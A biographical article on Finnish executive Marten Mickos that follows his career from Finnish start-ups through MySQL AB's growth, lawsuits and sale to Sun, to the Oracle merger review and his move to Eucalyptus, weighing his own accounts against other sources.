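# Marten Mickos: a career from MySQL AB to HackerOne

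## Who is Marten Mickos, and how did he come to run MySQL AB?

Marten Mickos (Mårten in Swedish and Finnish) is a Finnish technology executive, born in Espoo in 1962, who has run three software companies that other people founded. He led MySQL AB, the Swedish company behind the free database MySQL, from January 2001 until February 2008, when the American computer maker Sun Microsystems bought the company for about $1 billion. He stayed at Sun until March 2009, then joined the investment firm Benchmark Capital and later Index Ventures as an entrepreneur in residence, a temporary role for experienced executives.

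Eucalyptus Systems of Santa Barbara, California, made Mickos its chief executive in March 2010, as socalTECH reported in *Eucalyptus Snags MySQL CEO* (2010). Its software let an organisation run a private cloud, which supplies computing capacity on demand, as Amazon's public service does, but from the organisation's own machines. Hewlett-Packard bought Eucalyptus in September 2014 and put Mickos in charge of its cloud business. He left in October 2015, and HackerOne hired him the following month. *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne* (Darrow, 2015) described HackerOne as a middleman between "good-guy hackers" and businesses with security flaws to fix. He ran the company until November 2024. He also sat on the board of Nokia from 2012 to 2015, and in 2025 he returned to his old university to set up a school for founders.

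### The Finnish years

Mickos grew up in Kauniainen, outside Helsinki, and went to high school in Jakobstad, a largely Swedish-speaking town on the west coast. This was good preparation for working at MySQL AB, which had two Swedish founders. Both his parents had trained as engineers. In *Believe in Something Bigger Than Yourself* (2011), a talk to students at Stanford, Mickos said he had decided that Helsinki University of Technology (now part of Aalto University) was the best school in Finland, and picked technical physics because it was the hardest department to get into. He also thought it was the least technical one and would let him avoid mechanics, construction and chemistry, which he said were beyond him.

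Mickos finished with a master's degree and did not believe he could have become a physicist. He says he kept a way of approaching problems. An equation that looks hopeless in one coordinate system can become easy in another, and he found that a business problem can also change when he looks at it from a different angle. He was speaking to engineering students some thirty years after he enrolled, so he had probably polished the lesson by then.

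There he met Michael Widenius, known as Monty, who mattered more to his career than the physics did. Mickos told Glyn Moody, in *An Interview with Marten Mickos of MySQL*, that they enrolled in technical physics in 1981. Widenius programmed all the time. Mickos thought Widenius was spoiling his life by skipping the parties, but was happy to play the games he wrote. The two also played poker in the same group of friends, according to *Silicon Valley Journey* (Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas, 2010), a book on Finnish start-ups published by the state technology funder Tekes.

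Mickos's first known company was Polycon, a software business he founded with student friends in 1987, when he was 24. Its main owner was Kaj Arnö, who had also studied physics at the university. According to FOSDEM's *Kaj Arnö* (2021), a speaker biography from an open source conference, Arnö was Polycon's founder, chief executive and main entrepreneur for 14 years, so Mickos probably had a modest part in running it. It is unclear when Mickos left Polycon. The two evidently stayed friends, since Arnö joined him at MySQL AB in May 2001.

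Databases came next. A database is a program that stores and retrieves records. A relational database keeps the records in tables of rows and columns and links the tables through values they share. A shop might have one table of customers and another of orders, with the customer's number on every order. To find all unpaid orders from customers in Turku, a program sends a single request in SQL (Structured Query Language), and the database matches the related rows in the two tables. The person writing the request does not need to know where the data is on the disk.

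Mickos worked in sales and marketing at Solid Information Technology, a Finnish company that sold such a database and had funding from the investment firm Apax Partners. Jon Udell is one of the few witnesses to this period other than Mickos. In *A conversation with MySQL's Mårten Mickos*, Udell (2003) recalled that they had met about six years earlier, after Udell chose Solid's product for the subscriber edition of BYTE.com, a computer magazine's website.

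At Solid, Mickos pushed through a plan to give the database away to users of Linux, the free operating system, without releasing its source code (the text that programmers write and can alter). He told Moody that this made Solid the world's leading Linux database in 1996. The company then cancelled the project to concentrate on high-end customers, and he resigned. He later said that he came to MySQL with "unfinished business". Solid eventually found a buyer, and Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas consider the sale a success for Finland because the firm employed more people afterwards.

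He gained experience of running a company in his next two jobs, first as chief executive of Intellitel Communications, a subsidiary of the Finnish telecoms operator Sonera, and then as co-founder and chief executive of MatchON Sports. His titles are on record, but it is hard to establish what either firm sold, how large it was or how it ended. STVP's *Marten Mickos*, the biography on Stanford's entrepreneurship site, covers the whole period with the phrase "multi-national CEO and senior executive positions".

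Mickos told the Stanford students that he "did six startups in Finland" before MySQL, and that he was a slow learner who had needed many attempts before he succeeded. He did not name the six. Polycon, Solid, Intellitel and MatchON Sports make four, if "did" includes working for a start-up as well as founding one, and if a telecoms operator's subsidiary counts. The other two are probably among the software companies, besides Solid, where he held sales and marketing posts. By 38 he had a lot of experience in small technology firms but no large success.

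### A free database for the web

Widenius, meanwhile, had been building a competitor. He and two other Swedes, David Axmark and Allan Larsson, had worked together as software consultants since the 1980s. In 1994, Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas write, the three noticed how fast the web was spreading and how poorly existing databases served it. Widenius added a layer that handled SQL to his own existing storage code, and the first version came out in 1995. He named the database after his daughter, My.

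Early websites often consisted of fixed pages written by hand. A site with a news archive, a catalogue or user accounts has to build each page when a visitor requests it, from contents stored in a database. With MySQL, a programmer without a budget could do this using free software: Linux ran the machine, the Apache web server handled requests from the visitor's browser, MySQL stored the data, and a script in PHP, Perl or Python assembled the page. Programmers called the combination LAMP, after the initials.

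The alternative to MySQL was expensive. Mickos told Moody that well-funded companies of the dot-com boom spent their venture capital on Sun's hardware, Oracle's databases and BEA's application servers. At Stanford, he compared the databases of that time to handwritten bibles, which were few in number, cost millions and were reserved for high priests. Mickos was making a sales pitch, and his own free Linux edition at Solid is evidence that cheaper databases existed. But large sites did choose MySQL. Yahoo had been using it for important applications for several years by July 2001, according to MySQL AB's press release *MySQL Community Threatened by Obscure .ORG Website* (2001), which also quotes a Yahoo engineer who belonged to the user community.

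Open source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on under its licence. MySQL did not quite fit that description at first. TcX AB's *MySQL Free Public License* (1995) let anyone run, copy and modify the program, but anyone who distributed a product containing it had to provide that product's source code and license the whole on the same terms, at no charge. Commercial organisations could not charge for distributing MySQL, whether directly or as part of a paid product or service, apart from a few exceptions such as unaltered copies on a CD-ROM. For Microsoft Windows users, TcX AB's *The MySQL license for Microsoft operating systems* (1998) made MySQL shareware, which people may try before they pay.

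In 2000 the founders replaced their home-made licence with the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known open source licence. The GPL requires anyone who distributes software built on the covered code to release that software's source on the same terms. MySQL's old licence already had a similar requirement, so the main change was that companies could now charge for copies. Mickos told Moody that the founders switched because they wanted MySQL included in Linux distributions, the ready-made packages in which most people got Linux. Few people objected to the old licence, but everybody had to read it, whereas nobody had questions about the GPL.

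The move to the GPL nearly ruined the founders. Monthly sales fell by 80%, presumably because many paying customers could now use the GPL version for free. Accounts differ on how long the recovery took. Mickos told Moody that sales were slower for half a year, while Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas describe a few months of slower sales. *The history of MySQL AB*, a timeline by the programmer Dries Buytaert on Planet MySQL, gives a year. The founders kept selling a commercial licence alongside the free one, which is called dual licensing, and had no investors to support them until sales recovered.

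### "A big mess"

By the end of 2000 the business had 15 employees. Mickos said in his Stanford talk that its sales that year were about $700,000. Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas put the number of users at three to four million in early 2001, while Planet MySQL's timeline lists two million active installations for that year. Both figures must be estimates, since people could download the program without registering. On either count, MySQL's annual sales were less than 40 cents per user or installation.

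Mickos recalled that when he joined, MySQL "consisted of four different companies of the founders". Three are easy to identify because they held the copyright jointly under TcX AB's 1995 licence: TcX itself in Stockholm, Monty Program in Helsinki and Detron in Uppsala. The fourth may have been an early MySQL AB, since an agreement with the American firm Progress Software, printed in the Hungarian magazine Linuxvilág, lists MySQL AB as a party alongside TcX, Widenius and Axmark.

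Mickos told Moody that the company had virtually no bookkeeping, no offices and no contracts, and called it "a garage startup and a big mess". He exaggerated about the contracts, since the founders had signed at least one, with Progress. Linuxvilág complained that this contract had no summary of its terms and guessed that one person, or a very small group, had drafted it. A dispute over it took the company to court within months of Mickos's arrival.

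The founders' account is more flattering. In the official MySQL manual, published by O'Reilly, the company describes itself as profitable since its inception, but with virtually no bookkeeping, that would have been hard to know. It is easier to believe that the founders spent very little, because the company survived losing four-fifths of its sales without outside money. Axmark (2009), in *MySQL's seeds of success*, attributed this to habit: "If you start with nothing, you get used to staying lean."

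The founders hired a chief executive because they needed to grow, and needed capital to do it properly. According to Mickos, they told him that the thing was "exploding in our hands". Widenius had shown no wish to raise money or manage that growth; his interest was in the code. The founders do not seem to have searched for candidates. Wilhelmina Douglas, who covered a luncheon talk by Mickos for the Swedish-American paper *Nordstjernan*, quotes him as saying that he was probably the only person they knew who had been a chief executive in every aspect of business, "so I guess that's why they called me".

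While Mickos was at Solid, he told Widenius that MySQL was a stupid idea and bound to fail, while Solid had a chance. By 1997 he had begun to change his mind. Widenius kept an e-mail from that year in which Mickos conceded that "you seem to be getting some traction". Three years later Mickos was helping the founders look for their first investors, and he told Moody that he had started doing so before deciding whether to join them.

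Mickos's explanations of why he joined vary a little with the audience. Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas report that he saw promising technology and good business potential. He told Moody that no great wisdom had gone into the decision, and he attributed it to serendipity and a hunch in an interview excerpted in Linux Today's *Former MySQL boss Marten Mickos talks open source*. The modest explanations are more convincing because, in late 2000, the dot-com boom had already ended, no open source database company had yet made anyone rich, and MySQL AB had just lost and then regained most of its revenue.

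Nearly all of this account comes from Mickos, who gave it years later, after the sale to Sun had made MySQL a success story. The Tekes book is the best check on it. A former MySQL employee, writing in openlife.cc's *Book on Finnish startups includes chapter on MySQL AB*, found the book's chapter on the company well researched and noted that Widenius and the investor Kevin Harvey had given interviews for it, as had Mickos. The book supports his account on the main point, that the three founders invited him in because the business had outgrown them.

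Short biographies simplify the date of Mickos's appointment. He began work in January 2001, and MySQL AB still called him "newly appointed CEO" in a press release that July. According to Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas, he was at first only "CEO-elect" because the corporation he would lead did not yet exist in its final form. He officially became CEO in October 2001, when the new MySQL AB was ready, and the company accepted its first venture capital that month.

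## How did he build MySQL AB, and why was it sold instead of floated?

MySQL AB gave its database away and made its money from the small minority of users who had a reason to pay. Their main reason was dual licensing, the founders' practice of selling a commercial licence alongside the free GPL one. Suppose a software firm writes a program for dental clinics and builds MySQL into it to store patient records. If the firm uses the free version and sells the combined program, the GPL requires it to give buyers its own source code too, which they may copy and pass on. A firm that wants to keep its code secret buys a commercial licence instead, which covers the same database without that requirement.

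A seller can do this only with code it owns. If an outside programmer had written part of MySQL and kept the copyright, MySQL AB could not have sold that part to the dental firm on closed terms. In *NuSphere*, Gross quotes Mickos as saying in July 2001 that Widenius had never accepted code from other people and rewrote the few pieces they donated.

In *MySQL Business*, a set of slides for investors, Mickos (2003) put 2002 revenue at €4.7 million. Licences, which sold for a few hundred dollars a copy, brought in 52% of it, and support contracts brought in 23%. Most customers spent very little. Deals above €10,000 made up 7% of all deals but 61% of their total value, and Cisco, Novell and France Telecom were among the few customers that paid more than €100,000. The company lost about €1.5 million that year.

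Dual licensing gave companies that only ran MySQL on their own machines, as Yahoo did, no reason to buy a commercial licence, because they distributed nothing and so had no duty to publish their code. Mickos needed something else to sell to the big websites, and from February 2005 he offered MySQL Network, a subscription to software and support that Novell also resold. Skelly reports in *The 'Ikea of databases' finds a Dublin home* that a later version cost $40,000 a year for unlimited use within one company, with round-the-clock support and live monitoring of the customer's servers.

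Only one MySQL user in 1,000 paid. Mickos told Skelly that he did not mind, because the others reported bugs, fixed some of them and recommended the product. He added that if one in 100 paid, MySQL would have billion-dollar revenues. Revenue was then about €40 million, and a tenfold increase would have brought it to about €400 million, so he must also have been counting on more users or bigger contracts.

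### Sued before the money arrived

In June 2001, Mickos had signed preliminary terms with a group of Nordic investors but had not yet received their money. He and Axmark flew to Massachusetts to renegotiate with Progress Software, which had made an interim agreement with the founders a year earlier and sold MySQL products through a subsidiary, NuSphere. Mickos told the Stanford students that Progress's negotiators asked for a break on the last Friday of the talks, and that when he and Axmark came back, a sheriff handed each of them an envelope. Progress and NuSphere were suing Axmark, Widenius and their companies for breach of contract and unfair competition, according to a case summary that McCullagh (2002) sent to his mailing list in *Boston judge to hear first test of GNU license used in MySQL*.

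MySQL AB had grievances of its own. NuSphere used "MySQL" in its product names and had just registered the address mysql.org without telling its partner. It also sold a package that combined MySQL with Gemini, NuSphere's own storage engine (the part of a MySQL database that writes data to disk and reads it back), but had not published Gemini's source code. Mickos argued that the GPL covered both because NuSphere had linked them so closely. This mattered a lot to him because if NuSphere could keep Gemini closed without a commercial licence, the dental firm could do the same with its own software.

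In *NuSphere says it never violated the GPL*, NuSphere's technical chief, Britt Johnston, told Gasperson that Gemini was a separate work that only connected to MySQL through a public interface. He had also complained to Gross that MySQL AB rejected NuSphere's improvements for commercial reasons, since it would not take code it did not own. MySQL AB did refuse such code, and Mickos replied that anyone who disliked the policy was free to publish their own version of MySQL.

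The lawsuit could easily have scared off the investors. Mickos was ready to give up, but John Wattin, the Swedish entrepreneur who was about to become chairman, persuaded him to offer the investors twice as many shares for their money if nobody withdrew. Mickos also appealed to their national pride, telling the Swedes that they could not leave because the Norwegians were staying. Nobody withdrew, and the company raised about €4 million, mainly from ABN Amro's Norwegian fund, Scope of Sweden and the Finnish fund Holtron. The founders gave up a lot but kept control. Their holding company still had 58% of the shares and options in early 2003.

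Mickos says half the money went on the lawsuit. This is a little hard to reconcile with his own slides, which show total general and administrative costs of €1.6 million for 2002, although some of the legal bills would have fallen in 2001.

MySQL AB countersued on 11 July, 26 days after Progress sued, although Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas put the gap at nine days. Gross reported in *Cease-fire between MySQL AB and NuSphere?* that NuSphere had published the Gemini code under the GPL within a week of the countersuit. The case reached a federal court in Boston in February 2002, and free software programmers followed it closely because no American court had yet tested the GPL.

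In *Progress Software Corp. v. MySQL AB*, Judge Saris (2002) found that the interim agreement had ended after August 2000. She barred Progress from selling products under the MySQL name until a trial, but refused to stop it from distributing the software. She thought MySQL AB seemed to have "the better argument" on the GPL, but considered the matter open to fair dispute. She was also not convinced that the July release had failed to cure the breach, and stopping distribution would have badly hurt NuSphere's business.

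The two companies settled without a trial in November 2002. According to Linux Today's *MySQL AB and Nusphere Corporation Announce Settlement*, they resolved the ownership of the trademarks and domain names, NuSphere signed over the copyright in everything it had contributed to MySQL, and MySQL AB confirmed in a letter that NuSphere was complying with the GPL. Mickos says that MySQL AB also received a payment, which is absent from the joint announcement. His claim that "we ultimately won" is fair on the trademark but generous on the GPL, since the judge never decided that question. He is more convincing when he calls the case the best marketing campaign MySQL ever had, because the press loved the story of a small Scandinavian company and a big American one, and sales grew several times over during the case.

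### Silicon Valley money

In early 2003 Mickos set out to raise €10 million, at a valuation of €28 million before the new money. He wanted to move beyond websites and sell to large companies, at about a third of what Oracle, IBM and Microsoft charged. Kevin Harvey of Benchmark Capital got in touch after seeing a column in *Fortune*, and later became chairman of MySQL AB. On 3 June 2003 the company announced a $19.5 million round led by Benchmark, with Index Ventures also taking part.

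A note on the published copy of Mickos's slides gives $16 million for the same round. The lower figure fits better with the $39 million total the company reported after its next round, so the announced figure may have included the earlier Nordic money. The news worried supporters of PostgreSQL, MySQL's main open source rival. In *MySQL gets $19.5 MM*, Lilly (2003) told readers of the PostgreSQL mailing lists that theirs was clearly the better product but lacked corporate support, and reminded them of what had happened to Betamax.

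That year Mickos also signed a development contract worth millions with SAP, the German maker of business software, which wanted to depend less on Oracle's database. He told Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas that the contract gave MySQL credibility with conservative customers and paid for programming. But it also pulled the programmers towards the needs of traditional business software, while the websites that were MySQL's best customers wanted the database to handle more traffic. Some of these customers complained, and the partnership ended a few years later.

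### "InnoDB Friday"

MySQL could use several storage engines. The most important was InnoDB, which MySQL AB licensed from Innobase, a small Finnish firm founded by Heikki Tuuri. MySQL AB's own engine, MyISAM, was fast at reading but could not handle transactions, which are groups of changes that must all succeed or all fail. When a bank moves money between two accounts, for instance, the database must never take it from one without adding it to the other, even if the power goes out halfway through. InnoDB could handle transactions, and it also worked better when many users were reading and changing the same table. Any company that wanted to sell databases to banks and manufacturers needed such an engine.

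In 2005 MySQL AB tried to buy Innobase. Mickos says the talks went well until Innobase's owner, Tuuri, began to doubt MySQL AB's intentions and whether it would pay the right price. He blames "a series of missteps by me and the board and whoever", but doesn't say what they were. Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas add that Innobase then held an auction, and Oracle made an offer. Both accounts come from MySQL's side, so Tuuri may simply have preferred a better price.

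Mickos was at a board meeting in London in October 2005 when Charles Phillips, Oracle's president, called to tell him that Oracle had bought Innobase. Phillips said the purchase was not meant to slow MySQL down. Mickos thought his career as a chief executive was over, and he and Harvey flew back to California in near silence.

Oracle could not take back the InnoDB code that was already open source. But MySQL AB did not own InnoDB, so it presumably needed its contract with Innobase to include the engine in the licences it sold to firms with closed-source software. When that contract ran out, MySQL AB would have to renew it with Oracle, the largest database company in the world. The purchase therefore threatened the paid side of dual licensing more than the free side.

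Mickos's managers had met while he was flying. They came to his house the next day and spent four hours on a plan. On Monday he told the press that Oracle could no more kill MySQL this way than it could kill a dolphin "by drinking the ocean" (the company's mascot was a dolphin). MySQL AB pointed out that it had a multi-year contract with Innobase, and invited other programmers to write engines that could replace InnoDB.

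Oracle kept up the pressure in February 2006 by buying Sleepycat, which made another engine that MySQL could use. The same month, MySQL AB (2006) announced a third funding round of $18.5 million, led by Institutional Venture Partners, with money from Intel, Red Hat, SAP and a subsidiary of Sumitomo. Mickos told Lacy (2006), in *MySQL Answers Back With $18.5 Million*, that the company had spent hardly any of the previous round but wanted to be able to move faster "without weakening or appearing to weaken the company". Two weeks later, MySQL AB hired Jim Starkey, a well-known database designer, and bought his small firm.

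The crisis ended because Oracle decided to renew the contract on unchanged terms, though Mickos tells it as a story of boldness. He did keep customers and staff calm, although eWeek's *MySQL Users, Start Your Engines, Engines, Engines* reported that at least one software engineer was putting off an upgrade because of the uncertainty. Mickos would not tell eWeek how the negotiations had gone, but he later suggested that Oracle was keeping open the option of buying MySQL itself. MySQL AB thanked Oracle by naming it partner of the year at the next users' conference. It had not told Oracle's representatives beforehand, and they came on stage with some reluctance.

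### Fishermen

About 70% of the staff worked from home, which was very unusual at the time for a company of several hundred people. Mickos traces the habit to his first months in the job, when he and Widenius lived half an hour apart near Helsinki and never bothered to drive over. The founders had already been hiring people by e-mail, regardless of where they lived. By the time of the sale, the company had about 400 employees, in 25 countries according to Sun Microsystems (2008) and more than 30 according to Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas. Only about 30 employees worked at the Californian headquarters.

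Mickos looked for people with what he called a fisherman's attitude, who would go out alone in any weather and come back when they had caught something. He thought it was easier to fake work in an office, where a well-dressed person could go to every meeting and produce nothing, than at home, where people could only show what they had sold or written.

Mickos shared the company's financial figures, plans and problems with all employees. Once a month he held a conference call named Radio Sakila, after the dolphin. Listeners were muted but could type questions and objections into a chat channel that everybody could see. He watched the channel while he talked and tried to answer everything, however silly or critical. This openness did not extend outside the company. The former employee who writes openlife.cc and reviewed the Tekes book had believed, until he read the book, that even the phrase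 "InnoDB Friday" was confidential.

Mickos also tried to make as few decisions as possible. When people asked him to set a date, he asked why they needed him for that. He says that his staff often made choices he found stupid, and that those choices usually turned out to be right. For the decisions he did make, he announced a deadline, listened to objections until then and expected everyone to carry out the result. Not everyone did, and he admits that the company lost time and money to arguments that continued after the deadline.

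Working from home caused other problems. If somebody in Brazil was doing badly, a manager might have to fly there for two weeks, and the money the company saved on offices went to travel. Some young men with nothing else in their lives worked too much. Mickos told the Stanford students that he tried to make sure they had "a girlfriend or a mother, or a cat", or at least a hobby.

### The break with Widenius

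The hardest person to manage was the founder, Widenius. Mickos says that in the later years he concluded, perhaps wrongly, that Widenius was no longer productive and was not letting others lead. Mickos left Widenius an impressive title but "essentially stripped him of all responsibility", and Widenius responded by "starting to sabotage my work as a CEO". Mickos says that the board supported him, but that he was often ready to quit and stayed because he had hired half of the 300 employees and promised them a great future. He did not describe the sabotage or give any dates. One public sign of the change may be a February 2006 announcement in which MySQL AB (2006) appointed Taneli Otala to share the post of chief technical officer with Widenius.

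In TechRadar's *How the co-creator of MySQL came to love databases*, Widenius described a quarrel over open source in which many of the managers wanted to float the company and then start selling closed-source software. His agreement with the investors prevented closed-source sales until the company was sold or floated, after which he would lose his say. He said the managers still got the board to approve a closed-source administration tool, and put people in charge who drove away developers like him. "So emotionally I ground almost to a halt," he said.

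The two men therefore agree that Widenius was getting less done. They disagree about why, and each may have been reacting to the other. Mickos did not mention closed source when he told the Stanford students about the conflict, which is a large omission if Widenius is right. But Smart Data Collective presents Widenius as the champion of a community whose share of the programming had shrunk since 2001, which is hard to reconcile with Mickos's statement that year that Widenius had never let outsiders contribute freely. Widenius's complaint about the closed tool is stronger, because the company had promised its users open source and a product only for paying customers was a real change.

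### A listing or a sale

Mickos had wanted to take MySQL AB public for years. In his 2003 slides, he expected a stock-market listing within three or four years, but he also listed companies that might buy the business, with Sun first and Oracle last. Copeland (2008) reported in *Sun and MySQL* that Oracle made an offer in 2006 and Mickos rejected it. By 2007 the company was preparing to list on NASDAQ.

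Another bidder kept raising its offers that year. Rapo and Seulamo-Vargas do not name it, but Oracle is a likely candidate because, according to openlife.cc, it tried to buy MySQL several times. Mickos referred the bidder to his bankers and carried on with the listing until the offers became too high to ignore. An old contract then turned out to contain a clause that could have blocked any sale. Mark Burton, the head of sales, volunteered to renegotiate it and succeeded.

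Jonathan Schwartz, Sun's chief executive, had e-mailed Mickos at the end of September to suggest dinner. They did not meet until late November, and at the end of the meal the Sun executives said they wanted to buy the company. The next day Mickos told Schwartz that he had another bidder and little time, because he wanted to tell the staff in person at their January meeting in Orlando. Sun announced the deal on 16 January 2008. It would pay about $800 million in cash for the shares and take over about $200 million in employees' stock options.

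Sun paid a high price, about 13 times MySQL AB's annual sales. The Gartner analyst Donald Feinberg, quoted in Schwartz (2008), *Sun To Acquire MySQL for $1 Billion*, put sales at about $0.7 million in 2000 and roughly $75 million in 2007, an average growth of 95% a year. Growth had slowed to 50% in the last year, from revenue of $50 million in 2006. Mickos speaks of a "$100 million business", which would bring the price down to ten times sales, but he may have been rounding up or thinking of the year ahead. Widenius, who had no reason to flatter the management, told TechRadar that revenue was $70 million a year.

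Mickos chose to sell because the offers had reached the top of the valuation range his bankers expected from a listing. A listing might have brought more, but nobody could guarantee it, and the share price could have fallen afterwards. Sun was offering cash when the stock market was already weak. Harvey told Copeland that the plan had been to go public "until Sun changed our minds". Benchmark had an obvious interest in agreeing, because its 26% stake was now worth more than $200 million.

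The sale shocked many employees, because they had expected to work for an independent company with its own shares. Mickos says almost all of them came to accept it, and that he had no regrets, since business requires "passion but not sentimentality". Widenius was very happy with the sale. He hoped Sun would take the developers away from the managers he had been fighting and let them work on open source in peace.

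## What happened at Sun, Eucalyptus and Hewlett-Packard?

Sun made Mickos a senior vice president in February 2008 and put him in charge of its database group, so he still ran MySQL. Within two months he was defending a plan to keep some new MySQL features for paying customers.

### Paid features at Sun

MySQL's plan to reserve some backup features for paying customers came out in April 2008 at its annual conference in Santa Clara. The company mentioned it at a meeting for partners, and a former employee, Jeremy Cole, wrote about it on his blog. Version 6.0 would include a backup tool for everyone under the GPL, but only customers with an Enterprise subscription would get extras such as encrypted backups. According to The Register's *Sun may shut off high-end MySQL features* (2008), some users called this a betrayal of open source and others suspected a master plan by Sun. Mickos replied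 that he had made the decision himself, as chief executive of MySQL AB, before Sun bought the company, and that Sun was more likely to push him towards open source.

Mickos explained his reasons at length in comments on the blog of Percona, a MySQL consultancy, where Tkachenko (2008), in *Partially OpenSourced*, had asked whether MySQL still believed in open source. Mickos wrote that the company was not closing anything already open, that it already had a monitoring tool for subscribers only, and that money from such products paid programmers to write more GPL code. He added that anyone who wanted the extras without paying was free to write their own. He called the plan an experiment and promised to change it if it proved "wrong or stupid".

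One reader objected that features for subscribers would have more bugs, because fewer people would have tested them. Mickos had told Skelly that he did not mind users who paid nothing, because they found and fixed bugs. The company would lose that help with every feature it held back, so the objection was a good one. Another reader said the news had pushed his team to consider moving to PostgreSQL.

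In May Mickos withdrew the plan at CommunityOne, a Sun conference. The encryption and compression features would be open source after all, and so would the server. Kaj Arnö, Mickos's old colleague from Polycon, was now MySQL's vice president of community relations. He explained in OSNews' *MySQL Remains Fully Functional and Open Source* (2008) that MySQL AB had made the plan while considering a stock-market listing. It made less sense inside Sun, which had many other products.

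Mickos may not have changed his mind freely. *MySQL licensing redux* (2008) records that Widenius thanked him at the time "for doing the right thing". A year and a half later, Widenius wrote in *Help keep the Internet free* (2009) that Sun's top management had stepped in and forced MySQL's managers to retract. Widenius was working for Sun when he wrote the first version, but by the second he was campaigning against Oracle and had a reason to present Sun as the better owner. Still, the second version is consistent with Mickos's own remark about which way Sun would push, and with his return to paid features at his next company.

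### Why he left

The old conflict between Widenius and MySQL's managers got worse under Sun. He told TechRadar that Sun had assumed everything was perfect and left the managers in place. He said they then advised Sun to sell closed-source add-ons for all its products, while he and his allies went to Sun's developer meetings to argue against the idea. He thought highly of Sun's top management, but thought the trouble lay one level down, where a department would refuse to help another double its sales if it would lose a tenth of its own.

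Widenius's co-founder David Axmark left Sun first, in 2008. Widenius announced his departure on 5 February 2009. According to *Top MySQL Officials Leave Sun* (Schwartz, 2009), he was unhappy with how Sun had developed the latest release and thought the company was too slow to let outsiders take part. Sun confirmed the next day that Mickos was leaving too.

At the same time, Sun merged its database group with another software division and put Karen Tegan Padir in charge of both. Computerwoche's *MySQL chief leaving Sun* reported that Mickos would be an "open source strategist" until the end of the quarter. Mickos says he resigned, but it is unclear whether he decided to leave before or after he learned that Sun was giving his job to someone else.

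Mickos told the Stanford students in 2011 that he left because he had concluded that Sun would never succeed again. He thought its board was "completely misguided", but he also called Sun a wonderful acquirer and rejected press reports that it had handled MySQL badly. The business was growing. Schwartz reported that revenue for the combined software group, which included products other than MySQL, rose 55% in a year to $81 million in the last quarter of 2008. Mickos was right about Sun as a whole, which agreed to sell itself to Oracle three weeks after he left.

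Sun let MySQL's managers carry on much as before, and Mickos and Widenius may both have been describing this. It suited Mickos because he was the chief manager. Widenius wanted Sun to rescue the developers from those managers, so he considered it the main mistake.

### For and against Oracle

Oracle announced on 20 April 2009 that it would buy Sun for about $7.4 billion. MySQL was a small part of the deal, but it worried the European Commission, which has to approve large mergers that affect Europe. Oracle was the biggest seller of closed-source databases and would own the leading open source one. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 3 September, according to its *Case No COMP/M.5529* (2010).

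Mickos wrote to the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, on 8 October to ask her to approve the purchase. He argued mainly that owning MySQL gave a company very little power over its users. Mickos (2009) divided them into three groups. About 12 million installations were free, and their users neither paid the owner nor needed its permission. A few thousand customers paid for a subscription but could buy support elsewhere, and he knew of one large customer that had already done so after hearing about Oracle. Only the third group, a few hundred companies that bought commercial licences, really depended on the owner.

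Mickos did not think Oracle would neglect MySQL. Many people had expected Oracle to harm MySQL after it bought InnoDB in 2005, but Oracle had since invested more in InnoDB, which made MySQL stronger. If Oracle did neglect MySQL, he expected other programmers to fork it, copying the open code and developing it separately. He also argued that MySQL had grown by serving websites that Oracle ignored, and had appeared to challenge Oracle only because that was good marketing. This argument is a little convenient, since in 2003 he had told investors that he wanted to sell to large companies at about a third of Oracle's price.

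In his letter to Kroes, Mickos said he had no financial interest in Sun, Oracle or MySQL. However, he had joined the venture capital firm Benchmark about a week earlier, and he ended the letter by warning that venture investors would put less money into open source companies if large firms could not buy them. He probably believed this, but Benchmark also had an interest in large firms being able to buy such companies.

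Although Widenius had left Sun to start Monty Program, which was developing a MySQL fork named MariaDB, he said that forking would not solve the problem. The GPL guaranteed that the old code would stay free, but it provided no money to improve it. Only the copyright owner could sell commercial licences, so a fork could not serve a company that wanted to put MySQL into a closed-source product. He estimated that a serious competitor to Oracle needed $5–10 million a year for development. MariaDB was costing him €100,000 a month, and he did not know whether he would get the money back.

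He also thought that Oracle had a strong motive to let MySQL decline. He estimated that competition from MySQL cost Oracle about $1 billion a year in lost sales and discounts, far more than MySQL could earn. He wanted Oracle either to sell MySQL or to release it under a permissive licence, which would let anyone build it into closed-source software without paying. When people asked whether he was trying to keep something he had already sold, he answered that he was no longer on the board at the time and had learned of the sale to Sun after the others had agreed to it. The founders together received less than 12% of the price.

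The two men disagreed most over the smallest group of users, the companies with commercial licences. Mickos considered them a small and shrinking part of the market. Widenius thought that they, and the firms that built storage engines for MySQL, supplied much of the money that kept the database competitive. Widenius had the stronger argument about forks, because Mickos accepted that the commercial licensees would have to find another database or publish their own code. But Mickos was probably right that most users would hardly notice.

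On 9 November the Commission sent Oracle formal objections, stating its preliminary view that the purchase would significantly harm competition. Mickos's letter had evidently not settled the matter. The European Commission's *Rapport final dans l'affaire Oracle/Sun Microsystems* records that Oracle defended itself at a hearing on 10 and 11 December. On 14 December Oracle published ten pledges. Among other things, it promised to keep releasing new versions of MySQL under the GPL for five years, and to spend more on development each year for three years than the $24 million Sun had spent in its last financial year. Widenius dismissed the pledges as empty because Oracle had made them in a press release rather than in a binding offer to the Commission. His petition collected nearly 17,000 signatures, according to IT World Canada.

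The Commission approved the purchase without conditions on 21 January 2010. According to CDRinfo's *European Commission Unconditionally Approves Oracle's Acquisition of Sun*, it found that MySQL and Oracle competed in parts of the market but not closely at the high end, that PostgreSQL was a credible alternative, and that forks might develop in time. Mickos had argued much of this, but the Commission also took account of Oracle's pledges, some of which Oracle had already turned into binding offers to companies with MySQL licences. Widenius appealed in July.

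A year after the decision, Mickos told the Stanford students that Oracle was developing MySQL "masterfully" and with fewer delays than MySQL AB had. He did not think Oracle understood or cared much about the open source community, and small outside companies and large users had taken over many of the community's activities. He still saw no risk of losing MySQL, since Google, Facebook and others knew the code well enough to keep it going.

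### From Benchmark to Santa Barbara

Mickos was an entrepreneur in residence from September 2009 to March 2010, first at Benchmark and then also at Index Ventures, both of which had invested in MySQL AB. He says he was never in the office and had little interest in investing. He preferred to be with the chief executives of start-ups, and he put his own money into a handful of their companies. His rule was not to make such investments, but he made exceptions for brilliant chief executives he enjoyed spending time with.

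He then joined Eucalyptus, another company that other people had started. It had begun as a research project with money from the US National Science Foundation, and its six founders came from a university computing group in Santa Barbara. Mickos called their work the first private cloud platform in the world and said the founders were the reason he joined.

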